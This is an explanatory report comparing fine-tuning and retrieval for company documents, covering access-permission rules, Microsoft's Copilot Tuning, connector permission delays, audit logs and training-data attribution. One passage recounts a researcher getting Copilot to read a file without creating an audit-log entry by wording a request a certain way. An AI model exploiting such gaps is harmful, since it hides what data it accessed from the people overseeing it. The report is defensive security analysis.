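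| Who may use the model | Training documents | Permitted pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben and Chen | handbook (2) | 3 × 2 = 6 |
| Ana and Ben | handbook and Alpha (5) | 2 × 5 = 10 |
| Ana and Chen | handbook and Beta (4) | 2 × 4 = 8 |
| Ana | everything (7) | 1 × 7 = 7 |

Training on more documents reduces the number of people who can use the model, from everyone for the model trained on the fewest documents to one person for the model trained on the most. By this count, the lab should train the model for Ana and Ben, which covers 10 of the 16 permitted pairs.

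If an administrator names the intended users, the software can choose the documents by going through the files once and keeping each one that all those users may read. The choice is harder when the administrator names nobody, because the software then has to find the biclique with the most lines. That problem is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that is fast on every large graph. With just 40 staff groups, checking every combination would mean examining more than a trillion.

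Microsoft therefore uses a heuristic, a shortcut that usually gives a good answer but may miss the best one. For each distinct access list, it finds all the documents that everyone on the list can read, then adds anyone else who can read all of those documents. It discards results with too few people or too few documents, and picks the one with the largest number of people multiplied by number of documents. The hypothetical lab has three distinct lists, which produce the first three rows of the table. A model for Ana alone is never a candidate, because no document's access list names only her.

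The method is fast when a few lists govern many files, which Bhatt and colleagues expect to be the case in most companies. With 50 distinct lists and 10,000 documents, the first step takes about 500,000 comparisons. If one of the lists matches the best possible group, the heuristic is certain to find the best biclique.

The heuristic can fail when the best group is the overlap between access lists. Suppose ten documents are open to Ana, Ben and Eve, and ten others to Ana, Ben and Femi. Each list gives a score of 3 × 10 = 30, so the heuristic's best score is 30. A model for Ana and Ben trained on all 20 documents would score 40, but the heuristic misses it because no document's list contains just their two names. Bhatt and colleagues don't report how often this happens in real companies. It may be especially common in research labs, where people often work on several projects with different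 colleagues.

More seriously, the score treats all documents as equally valuable. Suppose the lab's handbook grows from two documents to 20. A model trained only on the handbook now scores 3 × 20 = 60, while the model that also includes Alpha scores 2 × 23 = 46. The software would therefore recommend leaving out the research. Bhatt and colleagues suggest a future extension that gives more weight to important people or documents. If each Alpha or Beta document counted as ten, the model for Ana and Ben would again score higher, 100 to 60. But someone would have to set those weights, and a research director who knows which documents matter might as well choose the group herself.

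### What a lab with strict compartments gives up

A larger lab might have 1,000 documents open to everyone and ten separate projects, each with eight people and 500 documents of its own. The lab could train one model on the common documents and give it to all 80 people, but that model would leave out the 5,000 project documents, which contain nearly all the research. Or the lab could train ten models, each on the common documents plus one project's documents, so that everyone had a model trained on everything they are allowed to read.

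The ten models needn't cost much more to train than one. The lab can train a model on the common documents, make ten copies and continue training each copy on one project. This follows the rule, because each copy has learned only from files its users may read. But the lab then has ten models to test, run and update. When the common documents change, it has to repeat the shared training and then the training for all ten projects.

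The larger loss, as with separate models for the Pentagon's compartments, is that no project's model can learn from another project. Suppose three teams each abandoned the same kind of data source but blamed different faults. Someone who read all three teams' notes might see a common cause. A model trained on all the notes might learn to warn the next team, but only the few people cleared for all three projects could use it. The argument for fine-tuning depends largely on know-how spread across many experiments, and this is the kind of training the rule restricts most.

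It also limits what senior people can do with their own model, because the rule covers everyone in a session. Ana can't use her seven-document model in a discussion with Ben. The system has to switch to the model they share, or to the handbook model if Chen joins too. The same restriction applies to an agent that writes into a shared project document.

A lab can recover some of what it loses if a person decides what to share. Ana could write up a general lesson from the three abandoned data sources, leave out the figures, and open the note to all staff. The lab could then train the common model on it. This takes an experienced researcher's time, and she may misjudge what the note reveals, but a research director makes the same judgment when advising a team.

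The lab can also combine the two methods by training one model on the common documents and having it retrieve each project's files with a permission check. Chen would get a model familiar with the lab's terms and procedures, plus the Beta passages relevant to her question. The lab would need only one fine-tuned model, although it wouldn't acquire any skill from the restricted work.

### Why weaker protections aren't substitutes

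Bhatt and colleagues reject the usual ways of training one model on all of a lab's data and making leaks unlikely rather than impossible.

Scrubbing the training data means deleting repeated passages or personal details. It works reasonably well for phone numbers, but research secrets have no standard form. Software that removes names and addresses would miss a secret such as "30% code", and if a person removed every valuable finding, there would be little left worth training on.

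Output filters can't tell which file an answer came from, as in Chen's case. Another approach adds noise to the model's output to hide what it has memorised, but according to Bhatt and colleagues, this often makes the answers worse without reliably preventing leaks. They object similarly to regularisation, which adjusts training so that the model fits individual examples less closely. They argue that suppressing a whole department's secrets would take such strong regularisation that the model would become much less useful to the people allowed to see them.

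Differential privacy is the most serious alternative because it comes with a mathematical guarantee. The developer adds carefully measured noise during training so that no single document can change the result much. In its basic form, the guarantee is

P[T(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[T(D′) ∈ S]

Here D and D′ are two training sets that differ in one document, S is any set of models that training could produce, and ε sets the strength of the protection. With ε = 0.1, including a document makes any outcome at most about 1.1 times as likely.

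Bhatt and colleagues raise two objections. The guarantee allows some leakage, and developers often need a large ε to keep the model useful. It also protects each document separately, but a project's secrets are usually spread over many related files. For a group of k documents, the factor grows to e^(kε). With ε = 0.1 and 100 documents about Alpha, the factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so the guarantee is practically worthless for the project as a whole.

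The developer can repair the differential privacy guarantee by defining D and D′ as training sets that differ in one project, so that it protects whole projects. But the trained model must then be almost the same whether or not Alpha was in the data. Ben wants a model that has learned from Alpha, so a model with strong protection of this kind is of little use to him.

The reply is more persuasive for know-how that many projects share. If 50 teams learned to check for duplicated data before comparing two training mixtures, a model could pick up the habit without relying much on any one team. A lab with many similar projects might use differential privacy to train a shared model on general working habits. It would still have to accept some leakage, which Microsoft's rule doesn't allow.

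### The product

In Microsoft's first documented version of Copilot Tuning, an employee approved by their company as a "model maker" chose files from SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing system, and then selected the security groups that would use the model. The software kept only the files that all of those groups could read, and suggested other groups to widen the range of usable files. Adding a group could only shrink that range, so the maker would presumably have had to replace one group with another to benefit from a suggestion.

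The software then generated training examples from the files, and subject experts judged the examples' quality in up to four or five batches. These labellers see material drawn from the files, so a lab should choose them from the groups that may read those files. Training took up to a day. Before publishing the new model, the maker could compare its answers with the original model's. Only members of the chosen groups could use the published model in their agents.

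By mid-2026 Microsoft had reorganised the product around templates for particular tasks, such as writing or summarising documents, checking them against company rules, or answering expert questions. Of the three kinds of tuning it offered, only model tuning changes the weights. Context tuning sets the agent's goals and the standards for judging its work, and tool tuning connects it to other software.

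Microsoft lists several techniques for model tuning. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on pairs of inputs and good outputs, such as a client's request and the contract a lawyer drafted in response. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, people or software score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Reinforcement learning is useful for teaching qualities that are easier to recognise than to define, such as an appropriate tone.

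As one example of reinforcement learning, Microsoft suggests teaching a model to avoid retrieving content from sensitive sources, including files with access lists. A model trained this way will usually avoid those files, but Bhatt and colleagues reject protection that only usually works. The training may be a sensible addition to a permission check, but it can't replace one.

According to Microsoft's guide for administrators, only the people and groups named during tuning can use a tuned agent, but its owner can change the sharing settings at any time. The guide doesn't say whether the software checks that newly added people have permission to read the training files. If it doesn't, the owner could give Chen an agent trained on Alpha, and the guarantee would depend on the owner's care. The software records file permissions only at the time of tuning, so later changes to them raise further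 problems.

In an earlier FAQ, Microsoft advised treating each model as a copy of its training data. This is a good rule of thumb for a lab, because it leads people to share a model as carefully as they would share the folder it was trained on.

Copilot Tuning is available only to organisations with at least 5,000 Microsoft 365 Copilot licences, which excludes most independent research labs. The first version also limited each organisation to ten model makers. In the later version, every licensed user in an eligible organisation can tune agents unless an administrator restricts this.

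Copilot Tuning is intended mostly for office work. Its pilot customers were the consultancy Ernst & Young, the law firm McCarthy Tétrault and the farming cooperative Land O'Lakes. McCarthy Tétrault used it to draft agreements and court documents from its own precedents. The first version accepted only Word, PDF and plain text files, so a research lab would have had to convert its code and experimental records and set the right permissions on the copies.

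Microsoft recommends fine-tuning for repetitive, well-defined tasks that depend on a particular style or on material that seldom changes. It says retrieval may be enough for broad questions or information that changes daily. Most questions in a research lab are of the second kind, so a lab following this advice would use retrieval for recent results and save fine-tuning for tasks such as matching the format of its technical reports. Microsoft also warns that tuned models still make mistakes and that a person should review their drafts.

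In June 2026 Microsoft began a private preview of a successor, in which customers' staff work alongside its engineers. Microsoft's *Frontier Tuning* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on a company's workflows as well as its documents, and repeats the rule that only people who could see the underlying data can use the resulting models. EY plans to give its 75,000 tax professionals an advisory agent built this way. If Microsoft applies the rule strictly, all 75,000 must be able to read every document used to train the agent's model, so confidential client files would have to reach the agent through retrieval.

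Microsoft reports that Frontier Tuning raised the task success rate in its own human resources department from 13% to 87%, but it doesn't describe the tasks or the system that scored 13%. Frontier Tuning also changes the agent's written skills and the software around the model, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from training the weights. Microsoft also doesn't compare the result with a retrieval system that had equally good instructions.

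Frontier Tuning is also designed to keep learning from user interactions, which makes the permission rule harder to apply because a conversation may contain passages from several restricted files as well as the user's own text. To keep the guarantee, Microsoft would have to work out who may see each conversation before training on it, and the announcement doesn't explain how.

Microsoft suspended the older tuning process in August 2026. According to itelio's *Updates to Copilot Tuning and transition to Microsoft Copilot Studio*, a copy of Microsoft's notice to administrators, the company would discard any tuning that hadn't finished by 20 August. Agents that already used fine-tuned models would keep working. Microsoft planned to open a public preview of the replacement in September and begin general release in December.

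## Withdrawing access and keeping records in Microsoft's retrieval and tuning products

Microsoft sells both designs to the same customers. Copilot retrieves files from SharePoint and other systems, while Copilot Tuning trains models on them. Their documentation lets readers compare what happens when people change projects, staff delete files, or an investigator has to find out who learned a secret.

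Suppose the lab uses both products for Alpha. Ben moves to Beta, and the lab deletes an Alpha memo at an outside partner's request. A month later, a rival seems to know that Alpha's training mixture is 30% code.

### Live queries and synced copies

A connector is software that lets an assistant reach files stored in another system. A live connector, which Microsoft calls "federated", sends each request to the source system, which checks the user's permissions at that moment. A synced connector copies the files and their access lists into a separate index in advance and updates the copy on a schedule. Microsoft's *Connectors overview* recommends live connectors for sensitive or fast-changing data.

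With a live connector, Ben's next search returns nothing from Alpha once an administrator removes him from the project's group, and nobody can retrieve the deleted memo. However, the assistant has no index of its own, so searches may be less accurate, as Google Cloud's *Introduction to connectors and data stores* warns.

With a synced connector, the old permissions apply until the next update. If updates start every T hours and each takes s hours, a change made at a random moment takes effect after an average of

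T/2 + s

and after T + s at worst. A weekly schedule therefore leaves old permissions in force for three and a half days on average, even if the update itself takes no time.

| Connector | When Ben loses access | When the deleted memo disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Live | next request | next request |
| Google's Gemini Enterprise, synced | next identity sync (every 30 minutes to 7 days) | next full sync (every 3 hours to 7 days) |
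| Microsoft's synced connectors, before the 2026 update | next full crawl (usually daily) | when a crawl detects the deletion |

By default, Google's incremental sync runs every three hours and picks up new and edited files, but not deletions or changes in group membership. If the lab ran its identity sync only weekly, the index could add the team's new memos while still listing Ben as a member of Alpha, and he could read work written after he left. The lab can reduce this risk by running the identity sync every 30 minutes.

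Microsoft's own synced connectors used to update permissions only during a full crawl, which ran once a day by default for most of them, according to Microsoft's product roadmap entry *Support permission sync missed in incremental crawl* (2025). An administrator could start a full crawl by hand, but the results could take up to a day to appear, according to Practical 365's *Extending SharePoint Enterprise Search with Microsoft Graph Connectors*. Microsoft scheduled more frequent permission updates for general release in July 2026 and had marked them as launched by October. Deletions can still take time to register, so Microsoft advises administrators to schedule crawls less than 14 days apart.

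### Microsoft's tests of rival products

In May 2026 Microsoft compared Copilot with ChatGPT Enterprise, Gemini Enterprise and Claude Enterprise by asking each assistant to summarise the same SharePoint file under different permissions and labels. Its white paper on the results, *Security risks for customers using other AI tools*, recommends Copilot, so Microsoft had a commercial interest in which conditions it tested and how it described them.

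None of the four assistants could open a file that the user had no permission to read. They differed most clearly on data loss prevention (DLP), a set of rules that restrict what people and software may do with sensitive information. When the testers labelled a file as sensitive and set a DLP policy to keep it from Copilot, Copilot followed the policy, but the other three assistants summarised the file. Their failure is less serious than it may seem because the policy was written for Copilot, but it means a lab can't rely on such a policy to cover every assistant. Anthropic's *Microsoft 365 connector security guide* says the permissions its connector uses "inherently respect" Microsoft 365's DLP policies, which appears to conflict with Microsoft's result.

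Microsoft also tested a situation like Ben's. An administrator can restrict a whole SharePoint site to certain groups, so that people outside them lose access even if they still have permission for individual files. In the test of such a user, Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini revealed nothing from the file. Claude replied that it had found the file and gave a high-level summary based on search metadata, such as titles and short extracts. Live access therefore doesn't prevent every leak. If a search result for the Alpha memo includes the sentence about the mixture, Ben could learn the figure without opening the memo.

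Microsoft also warned of a "stale permissions window" in rivals' synced connectors, but it reported no test that removed someone's access and timed how long each assistant kept answering. The warning follows from how synced connectors work, and it also applied to Microsoft's own. Microsoft's faster permission updates were still two months from general release when it ran its other tests.

The warning no longer applies to ChatGPT. OpenAI retired its administrator-managed synced connectors and now directs customers to live ones, according to the 16 October entry in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026). Office 365 for IT Pros' *ChatGPT Enterprise Connects to SharePoint Online* (2025) reported that the old SharePoint connector appeared to use permissions that let it read every site and file. It then had to match people's ChatGPT accounts to their Microsoft accounts, which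 could produce mismatches. The live version uses each person's own Microsoft account and retrieves only what that account can already open, according to OpenAI's *SharePoint app and setup in ChatGPT*.

OpenAI also lets administrators block whole SharePoint sites and exclude files with particular sensitivity labels, according to its *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*. These settings could close much of the gap that Microsoft found, but the lab would have to set them up separately from its Copilot policies and keep the two consistent whenever it introduced a new label.

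### What Ben and his transcripts keep

Withdrawing access affects only future searches. Ben keeps whatever he remembers or has copied, and his old chats with the assistant may contain passages from the memo.

Anthropic's connector doesn't cache the files it reads, but Anthropic keeps the connector's results in stored chats. OpenAI likewise applies a customer's chat retention rules to information that ChatGPT has included in a chat. Ben could therefore reopen a chat from his time on Alpha and read a passage from a file that the connector would no longer fetch for him. If he shares a Claude chat with Chen, she can't see the raw results, but she can see Claude's answer, which may state the figure.

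When someone leaves a project, the lab should therefore find the chats that contain the project's material and move them from that person's account to a protected archive, in case an investigator needs them later. To find them, the lab needs a log of which documents reached which chats, because a search for the word "Alpha" would miss a passage that never mentions the project's name.

### Copies made for training

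Copilot Tuning copies the chosen SharePoint files into a snapshot before it trains a model. According to Microsoft, the snapshot keeps the access lists from the day of tuning and doesn't reflect later changes to the files. The rule that only people cleared for every training document may use the model can therefore stop being met after tuning, even if nobody changes the agent.

If the lab shared the agent with Alpha's security group, removing Ben from the group should end his access. If the lab named him individually, the agent's owner also has to remove his name. If an administrator keeps Ben in the group but removes his permission for one memo, he can still use a model trained on that memo. Microsoft describes no automatic check for this mismatch. An administrator can block the agent immediately, but then Ana can't use it either.

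The deleted memo remains in both the snapshot and the model's weights. DLP and retention policies on the original files don't apply to the snapshot. If the lab's contract with its partner requires it to delete the partner's data after a year, a retention policy would remove the memo from SharePoint on time. But Microsoft keeps the snapshot for as long as the agent is active, up to two years, so the lab could still break the contract. itelio's *Customize Copilot for your organization with Copilot Tuning* (2026), a copy of Microsoft's notice to administrators, warns administrators about the missing DLP protection.

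Microsoft doesn't explain what happens to a model that is still in use when its snapshot reaches the two-year limit. If only the snapshot is deleted, the lab will still have a model trained on the memo but no copy of the training data.

To remove the memo completely, the lab has to delete the agent, which also deletes its model and snapshot. It can then train a replacement on the remaining files. A later section covers designs that can remove some trained knowledge without deleting the whole model. Labs could not retrain during Microsoft's suspension of tuning, which began in August 2026, so a lab that had to remove a document could either delete the agent and do without it or keep using a model trained on that document.

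An administrator might instead try to switch Copilot Tuning off for the whole organisation. Microsoft's guide for administrators is inconsistent about the effect. According to one passage, the "disable" setting prevents the use of tuned agents until someone turns tuning back on. But according to a table and a later passage, existing agents stay available and only further tuning stops. This difference could matter a great deal during a leak. The lab should block each affected agent individually, then confirm from an ordinary user's account that it no longer answers.

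### Who saw the secret

With retrieval, an investigator can start from the memo. Microsoft says each Copilot audit record lists the user, the time, and the files and other resources Copilot accessed for its answer. A search for the memo's identifier should therefore show everyone who received text from it through Copilot. The results won't include someone who heard the figure in a meeting or read it in a copied note, but they give the investigator a small group to start with.

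The location of these records depends on the type of connector. When Claude fetches a file through the live connector, Microsoft's systems record the user, the time and the file in the customer's audit log. With a synced connector, the source system would show the connector copying thousands of files, and only the assistant's supplier would know which ones a user later retrieved. OpenAI advises customers to confirm what its logs cover for each app before relying on them for compliance.

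Copilot's audit log had a gap until August 2025. Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio discovered on 4 July that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without recording that it had opened it. In Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, he explains that he could also cause this deliberately by wording an ordinary request a certain way. He first noticed the missing entries while testing a product that used the log, so other customers had probably lost entries by accident too. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes the fault as a gap in the contents of the records, so an investigator might have seen that someone had used Copilot, but not which file it had read.

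Microsoft rated the fault "important", told Korman that a full fix would arrive on 17 August, and allowed him to publish from the following day. It didn't assign the fault a number in the public catalogue of security flaws, on the grounds that customers didn't have to install anything, and it told Korman it had no plans to inform them. He objected that their past records could still be wrong. His argument is the stronger one, because a fix makes new entries reliable but can't restore the missing ones, and a customer who doesn't know about the gap may take the absence of an entry as proof that nobody read a file. Korman later learned that Michael Bargury, the technology chief of the security firm Zenity, had reported the same problem a year earlier.

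The fault suggests that logging depended partly on how the assistant answered. A lab would do better to log each retrieval in the service that supplies the document, before the model receives any text, because a user's prompt can't stop that service from making an entry. The lab could also use the daily test with planted documents to check that each permitted retrieval appears in the log.

Investigators also need a record of who could use a tuned agent and when. Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, failed to log some changes to agents' sharing and other settings for at least four weeks in 2025, according to Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026). Microsoft fixed this by 5 October, but Datadog reported in March 2026 that two of the four affected event types were again not appearing consistently. The report covers Copilot Studio agents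 in general, but it is relevant to tuned agents because Microsoft is moving Copilot Tuning into Copilot Studio, and the protection of a tuned model's training data depends on who can use the agent.

Even a perfect log can't show which training document a fine-tuned model's answer drew on, but it can list any files the agent also retrieved. The investigator can ask Microsoft support for information about the snapshot, which may confirm that the memo was in the training data. The agent's sharing settings show who could have asked about the memo.

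If the lab has kept the conversations, the investigator can also search them for the figure. A search for "30%" would miss "just under a third", but a language model could read several thousand replies and flag any that revealed the mixture. This would show who had received the secret, but not whether the model had learned the figure from the memo, picked it up from a public paper or guessed it.

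### Tracing an answer to its training data

Training-data attribution tries to estimate how much each training document contributed to a model's output. The most direct way is to retrain the model without one document and measure how much less likely the output becomes. If each training run takes a day, testing 5,000 documents one after another would take nearly 14 years.

Researchers therefore estimate the effect from gradients. Let g(d) be the direction in which a small change to the weights most increases the log probability of document d, and g(a) the same for answer a. A training step on the document moves the weights by about η g(d), where η is the step size, so it changes the log probability of the answer by about

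η g(a) · g(d)

The dot product is positive when learning the document also makes the answer more likely. The document's score is the sum of the results from every step on which the model saw it. If the Alpha memo scores 0.7, training on it roughly doubled the probability of the answer, because e^0.7 is about 2. The score is approximate because the weights keep changing and each step affects later ones.

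*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) applied a refined version of this method to a model with 8 billion weights and more than 160 billion tokens of training text. The method was better than the alternatives at finding examples that had influenced the model's predictions, but an ordinary keyword search was better at finding passages that stated the fact in question. Some influential examples had only trained the model to give the right type of answer or to recognize certain names. Influence and factual content matched more closely in larger models trained on more text, so the method may become more useful to investigators.

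So the document with the highest score may not contain the lab's secret. A memo about another project's mixture could have taught the model to answer questions about mixtures with a percentage, while the figure came from elsewhere.

OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, searches a model's full training data for passages that match the model's output word for word, and returns results within seconds. This works well for a copied paragraph or a distinctive piece of code. It can't trace a paraphrase, and a short phrase such as "30% code" might match dozens of documents. A match also doesn't prove that the model used that passage.

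A fine-tuned model is easier to investigate than a general one because its snapshot may contain only a few thousand files. The lab could search them for the figure, rank the matches by their estimated influence, and retrain the model without the most likely ones. A shortlist of five would take about five days at one training run a day, if the supplier still offered tuning and the snapshot still existed.

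The test can still mislead if several files contain the same secret. If the 30% figure appears in the memo, a progress report and a slide deck, the model may give the same answer after the lab removes any one of them. The investigator would have to remove all three together, which could show that the figure came from the group but not which file it came from. A retrieval log avoids this problem because it records which of the three files the system placed in the prompt.

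## ChipNeMo and later models trained on a company's own work

A company that trains a model on its own work gives up much of the control that retrieval offers. According to *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026), retrieval has become the default because fine-tuning requires a model's weights, which suppliers of commercial models often don't share. But some suppliers will fine-tune a model for a customer, and an AI lab has its own weights, so it can use both methods.

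A company may choose to train a model because its code depends on in-house tools that no public model has seen, or because its staff ask questions that no single passage answers. It may also want a model it can run on its own computers, so that no outside supplier sees its data. All three reasons applied to the chip company NVIDIA, which in 2023 published a detailed account of training a model on its internal work.

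### How NVIDIA trained its chip-design model

Liu, Ene and colleagues (2023) wanted ChipNeMo to answer engineers' questions, write scripts for chip-design software and summarise bug reports. NVIDIA's internal studies had found that debugging and checklist work took up to 60% of a typical chip designer's time. The experts who could help were often in other countries.

The ChipNeMo team collected 23.1 billion tokens of internal text. About half was the source code of chip designs, and the rest included documentation, bug reports and code for testing designs. They used only half of the design code but repeated the documentation two to four times so the model would learn more from explanations. They also mixed in 2.2 billion tokens from Wikipedia and GitHub to preserve its general abilities.

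They then continued the pretraining of Llama 2, Meta's open model, in three sizes. The largest, with 70 billion weights, took 20,500 GPU-hours, or about a week on 128 GPUs, which was roughly 1.2% of the computing Meta had used to train the original. The team had to keep the training steps small. Steps up to 60 times larger lowered the smallest model's average score on chip-design tests from about 50% to 26%.

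After continued pretraining, the model could extend a document but wasn't ready to act as an assistant, so the team trained it on tens of thousands of general conversations and 1,430 examples written by in-house experts, such as a request for a script paired with a correct script.

They also adapted the retrieval system by training its embedding model. For each example, a program picked a passage at random and a language model wrote a question that the passage answered. An existing search system then found similar passages, and the language model removed any that also answered the question. From 3,000 such examples, the embedding model learned to place a question close to the passage that answered it and away from similar passages that didn't. This doubled its accuracy at finding the right passage. The embedding model's weights were now trained on internal text too, but a user can't simply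 ask it for a secret because it outputs numbers rather than sentences.

### What training added, with and without retrieval

NVIDIA's designers wrote 88 questions about a store of 1,800 internal documents. Engineers' questions often assumed knowledge that the relevant passage didn't supply. In one example, the user asked which mailing list handled a certain kind of build error. The right passage named the list but didn't identify it as a mailing list. A model that had read thousands of company documents might recognise the naming pattern.

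People rated the answers from 1 to 7. The models in the first and last rows of this table had the same conversational training, so the difference between them comes from the continued pretraining.

| Model | No retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 1.99 | 3.46 |
| GPT-4 | 2.84 | 4.52 |
| ChipNeMo 70B | 5.12 | 5.68 |

Training alone helped more than retrieval alone, and the two together did best. Even when the search found the right passage, GPT-4 averaged 4.77, below ChipNeMo's average without any search. However, the retrieval store held 67,000 short passages, perhaps 9 million tokens, so ChipNeMo's training set was more than 2,000 times as large. A store containing all of NVIDIA's internal text might have narrowed the gap.

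The script-writing tests covered two design tools, one that NVIDIA had built in Python and one that used the Tcl language. On easy and medium tasks, the model passed if at least one of five attempts was correct. People scored a single attempt at each hard task from 0 to 10.

| Task | GPT-4 | ChipNeMo | ChipNeMo with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python tool, easy | 0% | 49% | 77% |
| Python tool, medium | 0% | 32% | 36% |
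| Python tool, hard | 0.0 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Tcl tool, easy | 20% | 45% | 84% |
| Tcl tool, medium | 52% | 56% | 85% |
| Tcl tool, hard | 1.1 | 2.9 | 0.8 |

GPT-4 failed on the Python tool because it had never seen the tool's commands. Liu and colleagues report no test in which GPT-4 could look the commands up, so the table doesn't show that training was necessary. For ChipNeMo, looking up commands helped a lot on short scripts but worsened results on hard ones. The hard scripts required several commands and an understanding of how parts of a chip relate, which a list of command descriptions doesn't explain. But each tool had only 25 hard tasks, so the result is far from conclusive.

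Continued pretraining hardly improved the summaries of bug reports. On technical summaries, it raised the score from 4.95 to 5.00 out of 7, while GPT-4 scored 6.30 without any training on NVIDIA's data. A bug report already contains most of what its summary needs, so a stronger general model was more useful than a specialised one. A research lab could expect a similar result when an assistant summarises a file it has just retrieved.

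The team also tried training adapters instead of all the weights. On the 13-billion-weight model, full training raised the average chip-design score from 47.1% to 57.7%, while the larger of two adapters raised it to 49.6%, about a quarter of the improvement. Designs that rely on adapters to keep each project's knowledge separate may therefore lose much of the benefit of full training.

NVIDIA trained ChipNeMo on design code, documentation and bug reports from across the company. If NVIDIA applied Bhatt and colleagues' strict rule, only people allowed to read all of that material could use the model.

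### The first comparisons on facts

Ovadia, Brief and colleagues at Microsoft got nearly the opposite result in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (2023), which tested whether three models with 7 billion weights each could learn particular facts. Their clearest test used 910 multiple-choice questions about events in the United States between August and November 2023, after the models' original training had ended. GPT-4 wrote the questions from Wikipedia passages, and people checked them. One version of each model was trained on the passages, another could retrieve them, and a third was trained on the passages and ten paraphrases of each.

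| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned with paraphrases | Original with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 48.1% | 50.4% | 58.8% | 87.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 35.3% | 21.9% | 39.2% | 58.5% |
| Orca 2 7B | 45.6% | 51.1% | 56.6% | 87.6% |

Guessing would give 25%, so Llama 2 scored slightly worse than chance after ordinary fine-tuning. With retrieval added, the models trained on paraphrases scored between 52% and 83%, still below the original models with retrieval. Fine-tuning had apparently made them worse at using what they retrieved.

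The team ran similar tests on anatomy, astronomy, biology, chemistry and prehistory, subjects the models had already seen in training. Retrieval beat fine-tuning in 28 of 30 comparisons, but usually by a much smaller margin.

The current-events test favoured retrieval because each question came from a single passage that was still in the store. The hypothetical lab's question about Alpha's mixture is of the same kind.

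Ovadia and colleagues found that accuracy rose steadily with the number of paraphrases. They suggest that a model has to see a new fact stated in many ways before it can use it. If so, one pass over a memo may teach the model too little to help Ben or to let Chen extract the figure. A lab that paraphrases the memo until the model can answer Ben reliably will also make the figure easier for Chen to get.

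Another Microsoft team, Balaguer, Benara and colleagues (2024), found in *RAG vs Fine-Tuning* that fine-tuning and retrieval could complement each other. They collected farming documents from the United States, Brazil and India, used language models to turn documents into questions and answers, and fine-tuned models on these pairs instead of the raw text. GPT-4 graded the answers to about 270 questions. Fine-tuning raised accuracy by more than 6 percentage points, and retrieval added another 5. In one experiment, the fine-tuned model used information from several regions to answer a question about a specific place, and the similarity of its answers to the reference rose from 47% to 72%.

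That last result suggests that training can help a model connect information scattered across documents, which a search for the nearest few passages often fails to do. But GPT-4 both wrote the test questions and graded the answers, so some of the improvement may reflect its bias toward a certain style. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (2026) raises the broader problem that a model trained on question-and-answer pairs may learn the format of the answers, or shortcuts to them, instead of the facts.

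ChipNeMo probably gained more from training than Ovadia's models because it was ten times larger and was trained on billions of tokens of related text, where important facts and terms would appear many times. A lab with a few thousand documents is unlikely to benefit as much.

### Whether newer models change the result

BMW compared retrieval and fine-tuning on its own car manuals and internal reports of vehicle faults in *Assessment of RAG and Fine-Tuning for Industrial Question-Answering-Applications* (Sturm, Pichlmeier and colleagues, 2026). The fault reports are a good stand-in for research notes because experts wrote them in a hurry, with many abbreviations, part numbers and error codes. The team tested two sizes each of GPT-4o and Llama 3 on 1,417 questions about the manuals, and the GPT models on 2,294 questions about the faults. For fine-tuning, it used more than 10,000 other question-and-answer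 pairs from each collection.

Retrieval consistently gave more accurate answers than fine-tuning. With retrieval, the larger Llama model matched GPT-4o on the manuals, although it started with less knowledge of them. On the fault reports, the original and fine-tuned models made so many mistakes that using them cost more than having a person find the answers. The study didn't test continued pretraining on the raw reports, so it provides little evidence about NVIDIA's method.

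Fine-tuning can look more effective when the model has already learned some of the facts. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (2026) reports that tuning raised the share of relevant facts in models' answers by 22 to 25 percentage points, though it also made GPT-4o mini's answers less precise. According to the paper, tuning may have partly brought out knowledge the models already had. A model won't have already learned a lab's unpublished results, so this kind of improvement is unlikely to carry over to them.

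Models can now read much longer prompts, so a lab could supply whole documents instead of chunks. *Agri-Query* (2025) tested this with a 59,000-token manual for farm machinery and found that putting the entire manual in the prompt gave significantly worse results than hybrid search. With hybrid search, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 88% of the questions correctly, and Qwen 2.5 7B, a much smaller model, answered 86%. Newer models may handle long prompts better, but a lab that supplies whole documents still has to check permissions and choose which documents to include.

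Agents that search repeatedly are a more important change. An agent can split a hard question into parts, search for one, and use what it finds to decide on the next search. *Agentic-R* (2026) notes that this works better than a single search on difficult tasks. An agent asked about NVIDIA's mailing list could search again for the list's name to learn what the list was. In a research lab, an agent could look for the memo that ended a project, then for the experiments mentioned in the memo.

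*Knowledge-as-Skill* (2026) points out that an agent searching repeatedly with an ordinary search tool can't easily tell whether the information is missing or it worded the query badly. It also can't browse the collection to see what is there. In a lab that restricts file access, the answer might instead be in a file the user can't read. An agent working for Chen could then spend a long time rewording a question that no document Chen can read answers.

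The old result therefore still holds for facts that a search can find, at least with the models tested so far. It is less clear whether ChipNeMo's advantage on questions that need background knowledge has shrunk. Stronger models make better use of retrieved text, and repeated searching can supply some of the missing background. But Liu and colleagues also found that larger models gained more from training, so the benefit of training may have grown too. None of these studies compares an agent that searches repeatedly with a model trained on the same documents.

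### Google's internal models

Google has trained models on its own software work for years. Google Research's *AI in software engineering at Google* confirms that the company uses detailed logs of its engineers' activity. The logs record small code edits, whether a program compiled, how the engineer fixed it if it didn't, and what changed after a colleague's review. Because they show how engineers work as well as the finished code, they could teach a model some know-how (see the next section).

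*Google quietly launches internal AI model named 'Goose' to help employees write* (Langley, 2024) quotes internal documents that describe Goose, Google's employee-only model, as trained on the company's engineering expertise. This sounds like a slogan for promoting Goose to staff, and it leaves unclear whether the training data included secret projects and who could use the model.

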